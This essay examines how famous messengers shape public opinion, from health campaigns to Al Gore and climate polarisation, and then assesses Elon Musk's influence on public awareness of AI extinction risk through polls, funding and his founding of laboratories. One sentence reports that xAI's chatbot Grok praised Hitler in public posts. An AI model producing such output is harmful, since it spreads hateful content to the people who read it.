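In 2020 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, who had won the Nobel Prize the year before, recorded video messages about COVID-19 for people in his home state of West Bengal. He chaired the state government's advisory board on the disease, so he was both famous and, to many viewers, an authority. According to J-PAL, a research network he helped found, the researchers randomly assigned the state's 1,264 postal areas to different messages. About 25 million phone subscribers in 1,085 areas received a text with a link to one of eight two-and-a-half-minute clips. People in the remaining areas got a text that pointed them to government information.

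Every clip asked people to report symptoms to their local health worker, and reports to health workers doubled. The share of people who had travelled outside their village in the previous two days fell by about a fifth, from 37% to about 30%. The share who washed their hands on returning home rose by 7%, from about two-thirds. The travel and handwashing figures come from phone interviews, and some people may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

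Surprisingly, Banerjee and his co-authors found similar effects on people in the same communities who had not received the text, The Hindu reported. If so, recipients must have passed the advice on very efficiently, which fits the two-step flow. The trial gives good evidence that a short message from a respected local figure can change behaviour during an emergency. But Banerjee appeared in all eight clips, and the comparison group got no video, so nobody knows whether a local doctor reading the same script would have done as well.

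*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the speaker's effect. In 2015 and 2016 the researchers recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, including musicians, actors and television personalities, and 9 organisations. Together they had more than 11 million Twitter followers. All of them let the researchers tweet from their accounts at random times, using a bank of 550 pro-vaccination tweets that the Ministry of Health had approved. The researchers also recruited 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students.

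The method relied on how Twitter displayed shared messages. Suppose a singer posts a tweet and a fan named Budi shares it. Budi's followers see the singer's name as the author and Budi's name as the person who shared it. If a student writes the tweet instead, the singer shares it, and then Budi does, his followers see the student's name and Budi's, but not the singer's. The messages come from the same set and have passed through the same people, so any difference in how Budi's followers react should come from knowing that the singer was involved.

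Messages that carried the celebrity's name got 72% more likes and shares from these followers of followers. A follower's decision to share a tweet could depend on who wrote it, which could bias the comparison. Alatas and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the follower was one of their own participants, whose account they had randomly assigned to share the tweet, and found much the same result.

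Celebrities' direct followers were about three times as likely to like or share a tweet the celebrity appeared to have written as one the celebrity had passed on from an ordinary user. Adding a source, such as a link or the name of a health organisation, reduced sharing by 27%. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people may be less keen to pass on a sourced claim because it seems less novel. The drop in sharing doesn't mean that people found sourced claims less believable. An actor who cites AI researchers might reach fewer people but convince a larger share of them.

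*When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reported that people who had seen two of the messages were twice as likely to share one as people who had seen a single message, and people who had seen three were two and a half times as likely. Further messages added little. Centola found a similar pattern when he sent people repeated emails about a health forum. This is some evidence that a cause gains more from several messengers than from one with many times the reach.

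### Messengers from the audience's own side

Many of the Americans still unvaccinated against COVID-19 in autumn 2021 were Republicans. Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2022), in *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues*, made a 27-second YouTube advert from Fox News interviews in which Donald Trump spoke in favour of the vaccine. They limited the trial to counties where fewer than half of people were vaccinated, showed the advert in a random selection of them, and compared vaccinations there with those in the other counties.

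Counties where the advert was shown recorded an average of 103 extra vaccinations each, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. The adverts cost about $100,000, or about a dollar per extra vaccination. This estimate is uncertain, which headlines about the trial tended to leave out. If the advert had no effect, chance alone would have produced an increase at least this large about one time in ten. A rough 95% range is from 50 fewer vaccinations per county to 260 more. The advert would still have been cheap for what it achieved if its true effect was a tenth of the estimate, but the trial can't rule out that it had no effect.

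The trial also tested more than Trump's endorsement. Stanford News' *Using Trump's vaccine endorsement to move the needle on COVID-19 vaccines* describes an advert in which a Fox anchor reports that the Trumps have been vaccinated and a photograph shows Ivanka Trump getting her vaccine. Some viewers may have responded to the familiar channel, or to the reminder that a vaccine was available nearby.

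Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) tested a similar approach on climate change in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. For a month, they showed online videos on the subject to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included evangelical Christians and retired military officers, according to *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views on climate* (The Journalist's Resource). In surveys of 1,600 people in those districts, Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points.

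This is probably the most relevant trial for AI existential risk, since climate change is also a large, disputed danger that nobody can avoid alone. An effect of a few points after a month of adverts is respectable, given how firm most people's views on climate already were. But both the speakers and the wording were carefully chosen to suit conservatives, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers also caution that a change in beliefs does not always change behaviour or support for policies, as The Journalist's Resource notes. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites earlier research in which only 22% of Republicans, compared with 83% of Democrats, wanted global warming to be a high priority for the president and Congress.

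Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much people follow their own party's leaders. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, told Americans that John McCain, Barack Obama or George W. Bush supported a policy. People did not become more favourable to the policy when the politician was from their own party, but they became less favourable when he was from the other one. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, found that Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told Donald Trump held, even when it was a liberal one. Trump may be unusual, or voters may have grown more loyal since 2008. In either case, leaders can evidently win devoted followers over to a policy and turn a party that dislikes them against it.

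### Did Al Gore turn Republicans against climate science?

In the late 1990s, American Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views on whether the world was warming, but by 2010 their views were far apart. Many people blame Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president from 1993 to 2001, who became the public face of the issue with his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. If they are right, having a famous politician speak about AI could also divide the public by party.

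Some people did dismiss climate change because of Al Gore. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* that when he first reached Congress, all he knew about climate change was that Gore wanted action on it, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef later helped change his mind, and he went on to develop climate adverts for Republicans.

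Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested a broader version of the claim. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to count how often news coverage carried messages from politicians in each party. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with later changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Their experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans supported the idea that the cues helped cause these changes.

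An essay from The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre, argues that Republicans rejected claims about climate change largely because of who kept making them. It describes the record of even mainstream conservative outlets as mixed, and argues that Republicans overwhelmingly heard Democrats and liberals calling for action. Environmentalists usually blame organised denial paid for by industry.

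The polling evidence is suggestive, but Democrats tend to talk about the climate when Congress is considering a climate bill, which is also when industry groups campaign hardest against it. Some of the apparent backlash against Democrats could be a response to those campaigns, or a dislike of the taxes and rules in the bill. The experiment avoids this problem, but it can only measure how people react to a cue on a screen within minutes of seeing it.

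Gore's own part is easier to check, because Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997, in which he was prominent. The share of strong Democrats who believed in global warming rose from about 73% to 87%, while the share of strong Republicans stayed at just under 70%. The gap widened because Democrats followed their leaders.

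Backlash is a better description of what came later. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether there was solid evidence that the earth was warming:

| | January 2007 | April 2008 | October 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 62% | 49% | 35% |
| Independents | 78% | 75% | 53% |
| Democrats | 86% | 83% | 75% |

Gore was most visible between the first two polls, when his film won an Oscar and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize. In that period, belief fell by 13 points among Republicans and by 3 points each among Democrats and independents, which is consistent with a backlash against him. But the parties were already 24 points apart in January 2007, eight months after the film opened. After April 2008, belief fell in all three groups, and it fell most among independents, who had no partisan reason to resent Gore. The recession is a more plausible cause of that later decline, because it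 made people less willing to worry about distant problems.

Gore may therefore account for part of the split, perhaps ten points of a gap that reached 40. Some of that share is due to other Democrats, who took control of Congress in January 2007 and began to promote climate laws, so saying he caused the split overstates his role. He seems to have been the best-known of many Democrats whose support led Republicans to see climate change as a Democratic issue. Hansen, a government scientist, was not identified with either party in 1988.

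Other evidence suggests that people's neighbours influence their opinions more than any politician does. In a statistical model of American climate opinion built by the econometrician Jan Magnus and others, social pressure shaped opinion much more than the media did. A politician's message could still have an effect if it reaches a few people who then influence those around them.

Democrats react against messengers too. *Backlash or reinforcement?*, a study of American opinion around Trump's 2017 inauguration, found that his administration's hostility to climate policy seemed to strengthen belief in climate change among Democrats and independents, while Republicans' beliefs hardly changed. So a messenger whom half the country dislikes can promote the opposite view. Elon Musk, whom the parties now see very differently, could have the same effect.

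### What a messenger can lose by taking sides

People can also lose trust in a speaker because of a claim, and then discount whatever the speaker says next. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023) later told some of the 4,260 participants in an online experiment about the endorsement, to test whether it influenced them.

Zhang's *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* reports that *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden did little to change anyone's opinion of either candidate. But Trump supporters who learned of it rated the journal as less well informed and more biased, and when Zhang offered articles about vaccines, fewer of them asked for *Nature*'s. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose.

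Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin re-examined the experiment in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*. They describe its main results as a large fall in Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, which had made the endorsement, and a much smaller fall in their trust in American scientists.

A Trump supporter who learns that *Nature* opposes his candidate may decide that it would publish alarming health news whether or not it was true. This suspicion is partly reasonable, since the endorsement does reveal something about the editors, but it is less reasonable when applied to a vaccine trial they did not conduct. The experiment showed the endorsement to people who might never have heard of it, so the endorsement probably did less damage in real life than in the experiment. An AI research institute that endorsed a candidate could similarly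 expect to gain the candidate almost no votes and lose some of its own audience.

### Which effects are large, and how long they last

The Indonesian trial is especially useful because Alatas and colleagues tracked the effects of a single campaign both online and offline. They randomly assigned some celebrities to tweet before a phone survey of 2,441 of their followers and others to tweet after it, so the number of messages people had seen by the time of the survey depended on which celebrities they followed.

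About 15 extra messages over a month made people 21% more likely to know the campaign's hashtag and 9% more likely to have heard about vaccination on Twitter. They became only 4% more likely to know that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, which matters there because Muslims can take it as a sign that the vaccines are halal. Since 58% of the sample knew the vaccines were made in Indonesia, 4% is an increase of about two percentage points. The campaign had no effect on the other three kinds of knowledge tested. The 2019 version of the paper reported 12% instead of 4%, so even this small gain depends a good deal on how the researchers analyzed the data.

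Alatas and colleagues found no effect on whether people had their own children vaccinated. Few families had a child due for a vaccine in those months, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. People who had seen more messages did report more vaccinations among their friends, relatives and neighbours. The campaign might have increased vaccination, or it might only have made people notice vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

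Effects on attention also look larger than they are, because researchers usually report them as percentage increases on a small number. If one person in a thousand shares an ordinary tweet, a 72% increase means that fewer than two in a thousand share a celebrity's. The "several percentage points" that Goldberg and colleagues reported amount to several people in every hundred, although the figure sounds modest by comparison.

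Most effects that researchers have tracked over time were short-lived. Sales of home HIV tests were close to normal again about a month after Sheen's disclosure. Hovland and Weiss's trusted sources had lost their advantage within four weeks. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) found that purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, rose by about 50% near cinemas that showed Gore's film, compared with other areas. The increase lasted two months, and few of the people who bought offsets because of the film seem to have renewed them a year later.

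Jolie is the main exception. *The Angelina Jolie effect*, which examined demand for British cancer services, notes that news stories often raise interest in a health service briefly but rarely for long. Jolie's story stayed in British newspapers for several weeks and returned in December. In parts of Australia, referrals to family cancer clinics tripled. American women were still taking more tests seven months later, though some of that probably came from a Supreme Court ruling in June 2013 that ended one company's monopoly on the test and brought prices down. New official guidelines on inherited breast cancer also came out in Britain that month.

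These complications may explain why the effect lasted. Women who read about Jolie had clinics, guidelines and a cheaper test available to them, and each woman who went for a test gave her sisters and daughters a reason to consider one. Johnson and Sheen also sent people to existing services, so services can't fully explain the difference. But an effect seems more likely to last if other people and institutions carry it on after the celebrity has left the news. Few of these studies followed anyone for more than a few months, though, and a small permanent change in belief would be hard to detect anyway.

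### Danger without a personal remedy

Most of these studies concern vaccines and medical tests, because people can take either one in an afternoon and researchers can count them. AI existential risk offers nothing comparable. The difference matters most for predictions about action. A purely self-interested person will act on a warning if:

probability of the danger × chance that acting prevents the harm × size of the harm > cost of acting

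If someone may have an infection, testing followed by treatment has a good chance of preventing the harm. If Sheen's news raises a man's estimate of his chance of having HIV from 0.5% to 1%, the left side doubles, which could be enough to send him to the pharmacy. A small change in belief can therefore visibly change behaviour.

Suppose Dana, the bus driver, believes there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that writing to her senator has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Her letter improves her own chance of survival by one in 20 billion. Doubling her estimate of the danger makes that one in 10 billion, which is still too small to justify writing for her own sake. If she also cares about strangers, the letter is much more worthwhile, because even at 5% it saves an average of 0.4 lives in a world of eight billion people. The figures are invented, but a messenger who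 wants the public to act on AI risk evidently has to appeal to something other than self-protection. People do vote and march out of duty, anger or friendship, but none of the health trials tested those motives.

It is harder to say whether the health studies overstate or understate how much a warning about AI would affect belief and worry. People may prefer not to think about a danger they can do nothing about, which would make a warning about AI less effective than one about HIV. But they also have less reason to resist the idea that AI is dangerous, because accepting it doesn't require them to give up cigarettes or have an operation.

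The health messengers also had expert agreement behind them, which no messenger has on AI. Nearly every medical authority supported what Banerjee, Trump and the Indonesian celebrities recommended, so people who doubted them could ask a doctor and hear the same advice. Two computer scientists may well give different answers about a celebrity's AI warning.

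## What did Elon Musk do for public awareness of AI risk?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, clearly drew press attention to AI risk, but there is much less evidence that he changed what the public believes. He has warned since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity, and he has paid for research on preventing this. He has also helped to found two AI companies and become one of the most divisive people in American politics.

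### Others warned first

Others, including Stephen Hawking, made the claim publicly before Musk did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, began speaking publicly about loss of control in 2013. In April 2014 he published a warning in the *Huffington Post* with three physicists, Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that creating AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on how to avoid that outcome. The group had an expert in Russell, a household name in Hawking, and a news peg in *Transcendence*, a new film in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer.

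Two months later, in June, Musk told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and he brought up *The Terminator*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. In August he recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to his Twitter followers and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also said he hoped that humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

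On 24 October 2014, Musk told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) quotes his best-remembered line, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and reports that he also called for international regulation.

### What Musk did next

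In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded the year before. That December he, Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Musk still says that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. In a December 2026 interview, published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that Page had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to humans, and that he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. This is only Musk's side of the argument. He left OpenAI's board in 2018.

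In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", and that governments should regulate it without waiting for a disaster. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a businessman ask for rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the government should first learn what was going on.

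On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed it, along with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 others. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter, and he announced it in July.

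In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote that it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass it. The governor vetoed it a month later.

Musk returned to the subject often in 2026. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in May, he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI kills everyone (Attack of the Fanboy, *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*). The same article gives his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI as 10–20%. On 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, Musk answered "Dario is right" (Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

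He soon narrowed this endorsement. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that he agreed with Amodei about the danger but did not accept the whole plan. At a conference in Los Angeles on 15 September, he proposed that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release, so that no company would be evaluating its own models. Someone there asked him whether everyone would be dead in ten years. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, he replied that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we will all die some day. He then gave a serious answer about AI taking control of military systems and ordering a nuclear launch.

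In October Musk predicted that very persuasive AI systems would overwhelm many people and said "I might be one of them", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI*. In the December interview he again described humans as a possible boot loader for AI. He has made much the same claim for twelve years, while his own position in the industry has changed completely.

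### Press attention

Some journalists covered the warning because it came from Musk. The Christian Science Monitor opened its October 2014 article by saying that "the world listens" when such a pioneer worries about AI, and compared him to Tony Stark, the inventor in Iron Man. The article also quoted an investor, Roger McNamee, who thought it irrelevant to worry about AI when governments were starting wars they could not win and people might pollute the earth beyond repair first. Musk's fame therefore also brought publicity to people who dismissed the risk.

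*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the best measurement of news coverage in this period. Fast and Horvitz collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark whether it was optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes and fears it expressed. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

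The timing limits how much of this Musk can have caused. Articles about AI began to increase sharply in late 2009, more than four years before he said anything on the subject. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear but note that the increase followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting at which computer scientists had discussed loss of control. Horvitz had helped lead that meeting. Coverage in the *Times* also stayed two to three times more optimistic than pessimistic throughout.

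The figures on loss of control also rest on little data. The readers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few extra articles could change the trend. Fast and Horvitz also counted by year, so their figures can't separate Musk's remarks in October 2014 from Hawking's article in April, Bostrom's book in July, or the December interview in which Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Hawking's warnings made headlines around the world, so the subject would probably have reached the news in 2014 even if Musk had said nothing.

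Reporters came to use Musk and Stephen Hawking as shorthand for worry about AI risk. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article explaining what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" to worry, and they cite a newspaper report about Musk as their example of calls to regulate AI for the sake of human survival. In 2023, Reuters headlined its story on the pause letter "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause", although the signatories also included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

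Musk's phrase has also lasted much longer than interest in Charlie Sheen's announcement did. TechRadar ran the "demon" line as its quote of the day in July 2026, nearly twelve years after Musk said it (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). The phrase may have lasted partly because Musk kept returning to the subject, whereas Sheen made only one announcement. But people can remember a phrase for years without believing it.

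### Public belief and worry

In spring 2015, Monmouth University pollsters asked 1,005 American adults how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. When they asked another 805 adults the same question in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, 55% were worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%.

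Given the sampling error in both polls, the true rise could be anywhere from about 4 to 18 points. The rise was specific to the fear Musk had talked about. Americans were no more pessimistic in 2023 about AI's effects on jobs, their quality of life or society as a whole; each of those figures moved by two points or less. If general unease about technology had caused the rise, these answers should have become more negative too. A specific warning about human survival, from Musk or anyone else, fits the pattern better.

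However, people who followed AI news were no more worried than people who didn't. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. Monmouth again found similar levels of concern across these groups in 2023. If news reports of Musk's warnings had frightened people, those who saw the most news should have been the most frightened.

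The same figures can show whether the growing audience for AI news explains the rise in worry. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI went from 12% to 35%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. Suppose that each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015. The total in 2023 would then have been:

0.35 × 44% + 0.52 × 42% + 0.13 × 47% ≈ 43%

This is one point below the 2015 figure and twelve points below Monmouth's, so greater attention to AI news explains none of the rise.

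Adults under 35 learned more about AI than any other age group, but their worry hardly changed. The share who had heard a lot about it rose from 12% to 45%.

| Age | Worried in 2015 | Worried in 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 42% | 46% | +4 |
| 35–54 | 43% | 55% | +12 |
| 55 and over | 49% | 61% | +12 |

With only a few hundred people in each group, part of the difference between the young and the old could be chance.

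These comparisons don't rule out an effect. Graduates were more likely than other people to have heard a lot about AI in 2015, and less likely to worry about it (28%, compared with 54% of those with a high school education or less). Their lower concern could hide an effect of news on everyone else. People who follow the news also hear about AI's benefits, which might cancel out the warnings. In the two-step flow model, someone who reads nothing about AI can still pick up Musk's view from a relative who does.

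Other causes are possible too. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before the second poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. By then Hawking, Gates and many researchers had also warned about AI. Distrust of AI also predates these warnings. In a 1987 poll by another pollster, 39% of Americans expected AI to do society more harm than good, close to the 42% who said so in 2015.

Musk may have made people more worried about AI, but he did not put it high on their list of dangers. In December 2022, when researchers asked people to name possible causes of human extinction, only about 7% mentioned AI. A month later, a Monmouth poll found that 55% were worried about it. The respondents were different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that only Monmouth's question mentioned AI. After eight years of Musk's warnings, many people agreed that AI was worrying if a pollster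 raised it, but few thought of it on their own. Nobody seems to know what the 7% figure would have been in 2013, though, so awareness could have risen a lot, for example from 1%, and still been low.

The pause letter does not seem to have produced a jump in worry either. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. 46% were very or somewhat concerned, lower than Monmouth's figure from before the letter. YouGov asked about a more definite outcome than Monmouth did, so comparing the two polls can't establish that worry fell. More people were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI.

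### Money for research

Musk's effect on research funding is easier to see. When he gave his $10 million, the few groups that specialised in preventing AI catastrophe probably spent at most a few million dollars a year combined. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced grants totalling about $7 million for 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Many of the grants went to academics at well-known universities who had not worked on the subject before.

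Musk's money may have done more than his speeches to improve researchers' opinion of the subject. Computer scientists who found talk of demons embarrassing could still apply for grants to study how to make a system's behaviour predictable. By 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper co-written by researchers at Google and OpenAI, had broken the subject into ordinary engineering questions, and leading conferences had begun to hold workshops on it. The grants don't explain all of this interest, because AI systems were also improving quickly, which made the problems seem less remote.

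Without Musk, another donor would probably have funded the field soon. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been studying AI risk independently, added about $1.2 million to the 2015 grants and later gave far more than Musk had. Musk therefore seems to have brought the funding forward by a year or two, when the field was small enough for that to matter.

### New laboratories

Musk's most important contribution to public awareness may turn out to be helping to found OpenAI, which he did because he feared what Google would do with AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT made AI familiar to ordinary people within weeks. By January 2023, six in ten Americans had heard of such products, whereas in 2015, after months of warnings from Musk and Hawking, three in ten had not heard of the term "artificial intelligence". People who use a chatbot can see for themselves, in a way they can't from a speech, that machines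 now do things only humans used to do.

It's uncertain how much of this to credit to Musk. He lent OpenAI his name when it was recruiting researchers who could have earned far more elsewhere. But Altman had been writing about the dangers of AI before they founded it. OpenAI has also said that Musk gave less than $45 million while it was a nonprofit, about half of what other donors gave. He left more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Google also had a capable chatbot by then, so the public would probably have used one soon anyway.

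If OpenAI did depend on Musk, his fear of AI also sped up AI development. He wanted a counterweight to Google, whose laboratory he considered dangerous. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI, which left at least four laboratories competing. This counts against him if competition makes companies careless, though it may count in his favour if Google alone would have been worse.

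### Does it matter that he is not an expert?

Musk studied physics and economics and has never worked as an AI researcher, so his view is weak evidence that the danger is real. In 2014 he was openly repeating an argument from Bostrom's book, so his agreement added little to Bostrom's argument.

A messenger doesn't need to be an expert to tell people that experts are worried. Einstein did little of the science behind the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's warning on fallout, but his name helped get the warning into newspapers. A reader who heard about AI risk from Musk in 2014 could go on to find Stuart Russell, an AI researcher with strong credentials. Few readers would have heard of him otherwise. Musk had also invested in DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, so he knew more about its progress than most outsiders.

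His track record is a better reason for doubt, because laypeople can check it. In November 2014 he wrote in an online comment, which he soon deleted, that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later AI had caused some harm, but nothing like what he seemed to have in mind. In 2019 he said Tesla would have a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, and it had none. Someone who applied Goldman's test would conclude that Musk expects AI to advance faster than it does. That is a reason to discount his dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that the danger exists.

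### Did the demon do harm?

Many AI researchers disliked the warnings of 2014 and 2015. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun played down the danger, and reporters wanted to hear from them because their neural networks were starting to work. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to people who warned of an AI apocalypse, and news reports named Musk and Hawking as the winners.

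The imagery was easy to criticize because a demon is evil, while the argument about instrumental convergence requires only that an AI pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival. People who know the argument only from the headline could reasonably find it silly. But according to Kedmey, Musk went on to describe stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and is wrong. That comparison was about people who overestimate their control, which is what Russell was worried about.

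Calmer language probably wouldn't have won researchers over. Russell used it, and many of them dismissed him too, as a member of an older school of AI that neural networks had overtaken. They dismissed Bostrom's sober, academic book as philosophy. They had their own reasons to reject the warning, having spent decades on an unfashionable idea that had only just begun to succeed.

Their hostility also didn't last, so any damage Musk's words did to the cause among experts was temporary. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for research to keep AI safe and beneficial, without any talk of demons. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk and many leading AI researchers. By 2016 most researchers treated safety as a respectable speciality, although few were interested in it themselves. Hinton and Bengio later became two of the best-known people to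 warn of extinction.

### Can people believe someone who builds what he warns of?

Musk says that AI might kill everyone, and he owns a company that is trying to build the most powerful AI in the world. He explained this in an October 2026 podcast with the writer Walter Isaacson, saying that he could not stop the technology alone and so decided to take part in developing it instead of watching, according to АиФ's *Маск заявил о риске гибели цивилизации из-за нейросетей*.

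Musk's answer is consistent, and the heads of other AI companies give a similar one. It assumes that others will build dangerous AI whether or not he does, and that his version will be enough safer than theirs to make up for the extra competition. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is hard to defend, since in July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for publishing too little about how it tests its models. Some journalists no longer take his reasoning seriously. The summary of *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) describes his reason for building powerful AI before others do as "completely incomprehensible".

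Musk's warning about AI can be true even though he builds AI. But his incentives affect how much it should persuade a listener, and those incentives have changed a good deal over the years.

| Date | What Musk did | What he stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Called AI an existential threat | Owned no AI laboratory and risked ridicule |
| January 2015 | Gave $10 million for safety research | Lost the money |
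| March 2023 | Signed the pause letter | Had just started a rival to OpenAI, which a pause would have held back |
| August 2024 | Supported SB 1047 | xAI would have had to comply |
| September 2026 | Wrote "Dario is right" | Committed himself to nothing |

The pause letter is the weakest evidence that Musk's concern was sincere. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no model, so delaying OpenAI by six months would have helped Musk whether or not AI was dangerous. His support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill and Musk had the same reasons to oppose it. Even so, a smaller company may welcome rules that also restrain its larger rivals.

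In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) similarly argues that Musk's three words in September 2026 required nothing of him. Altman at least promised to let outside evaluators into his company. Grech also criticizes both men for not defending the position after President Trump rejected it. Musk spoke about safety again three days after his post, but he was arguing for a different plan. Under that plan, xAI would have to open its models to competitors, which is a real sacrifice, but it would also benefit from an early look at theirs.

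At the same conference, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for telling people there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like. The criticism applies equally to him, since his own estimate is at least as high and SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, had already sold shares to the public. But he also said that people should believe these companies when they call their models extremely dangerous, which is a better response than treating the contradiction as proof that the warnings are insincere.

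The strongest evidence that Musk is sincere is that he gave the warning in 2014, long before he had an AI company to promote. That makes it hard to dismiss everything he says about AI as marketing.

### Did his politics change who listens?

When Musk first warned about AI, Americans knew him mainly for electric cars and rockets, and liking him did not mark someone as a Republican or a Democrat. This changed after he bought Twitter and announced that he would vote Republican, both in 2022. In 2024 he became one of Donald Trump's largest donors, and in early 2025 he led the administration's effort to cut federal agencies. A Pew Research Center survey from that time found that roughly three-quarters of Republicans viewed him favourably and about 85% of Democrats viewed him unfavourably. His standing with Republicans fell after he quarrelled with Trump that June. He later backed the party again,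 spending about $250 million on its candidates for Congress in 2026, according to Rediff's *Brave new world*.

A person's general opinion of Musk may differ from their trust in him on AI. A CNBC and Generation Lab survey of August 2026 asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* reports that 70% said they didn't trust Musk (Wilkins, 2026). A majority also distrusted each of the other eight technology leaders on the list (Euronews, 2026).

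Musk did no worse in the survey than his peers. Wilkins reports that 71% distrusted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and 69% distrusted Altman, though neither has led a campaign against federal agencies. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* puts distrust of Amodei at about 76%, although he is far less well known and has called for slower development. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him and 65% not. These figures add up to 100%, so people who had never heard of an executive seem to have had no way to say so, and some of the distrust of Amodei may just be unfamiliarity. Young people seem to distrust the heads of AI companies as a group, and there is no sign in the survey that Musk's politics made them distrust him more.

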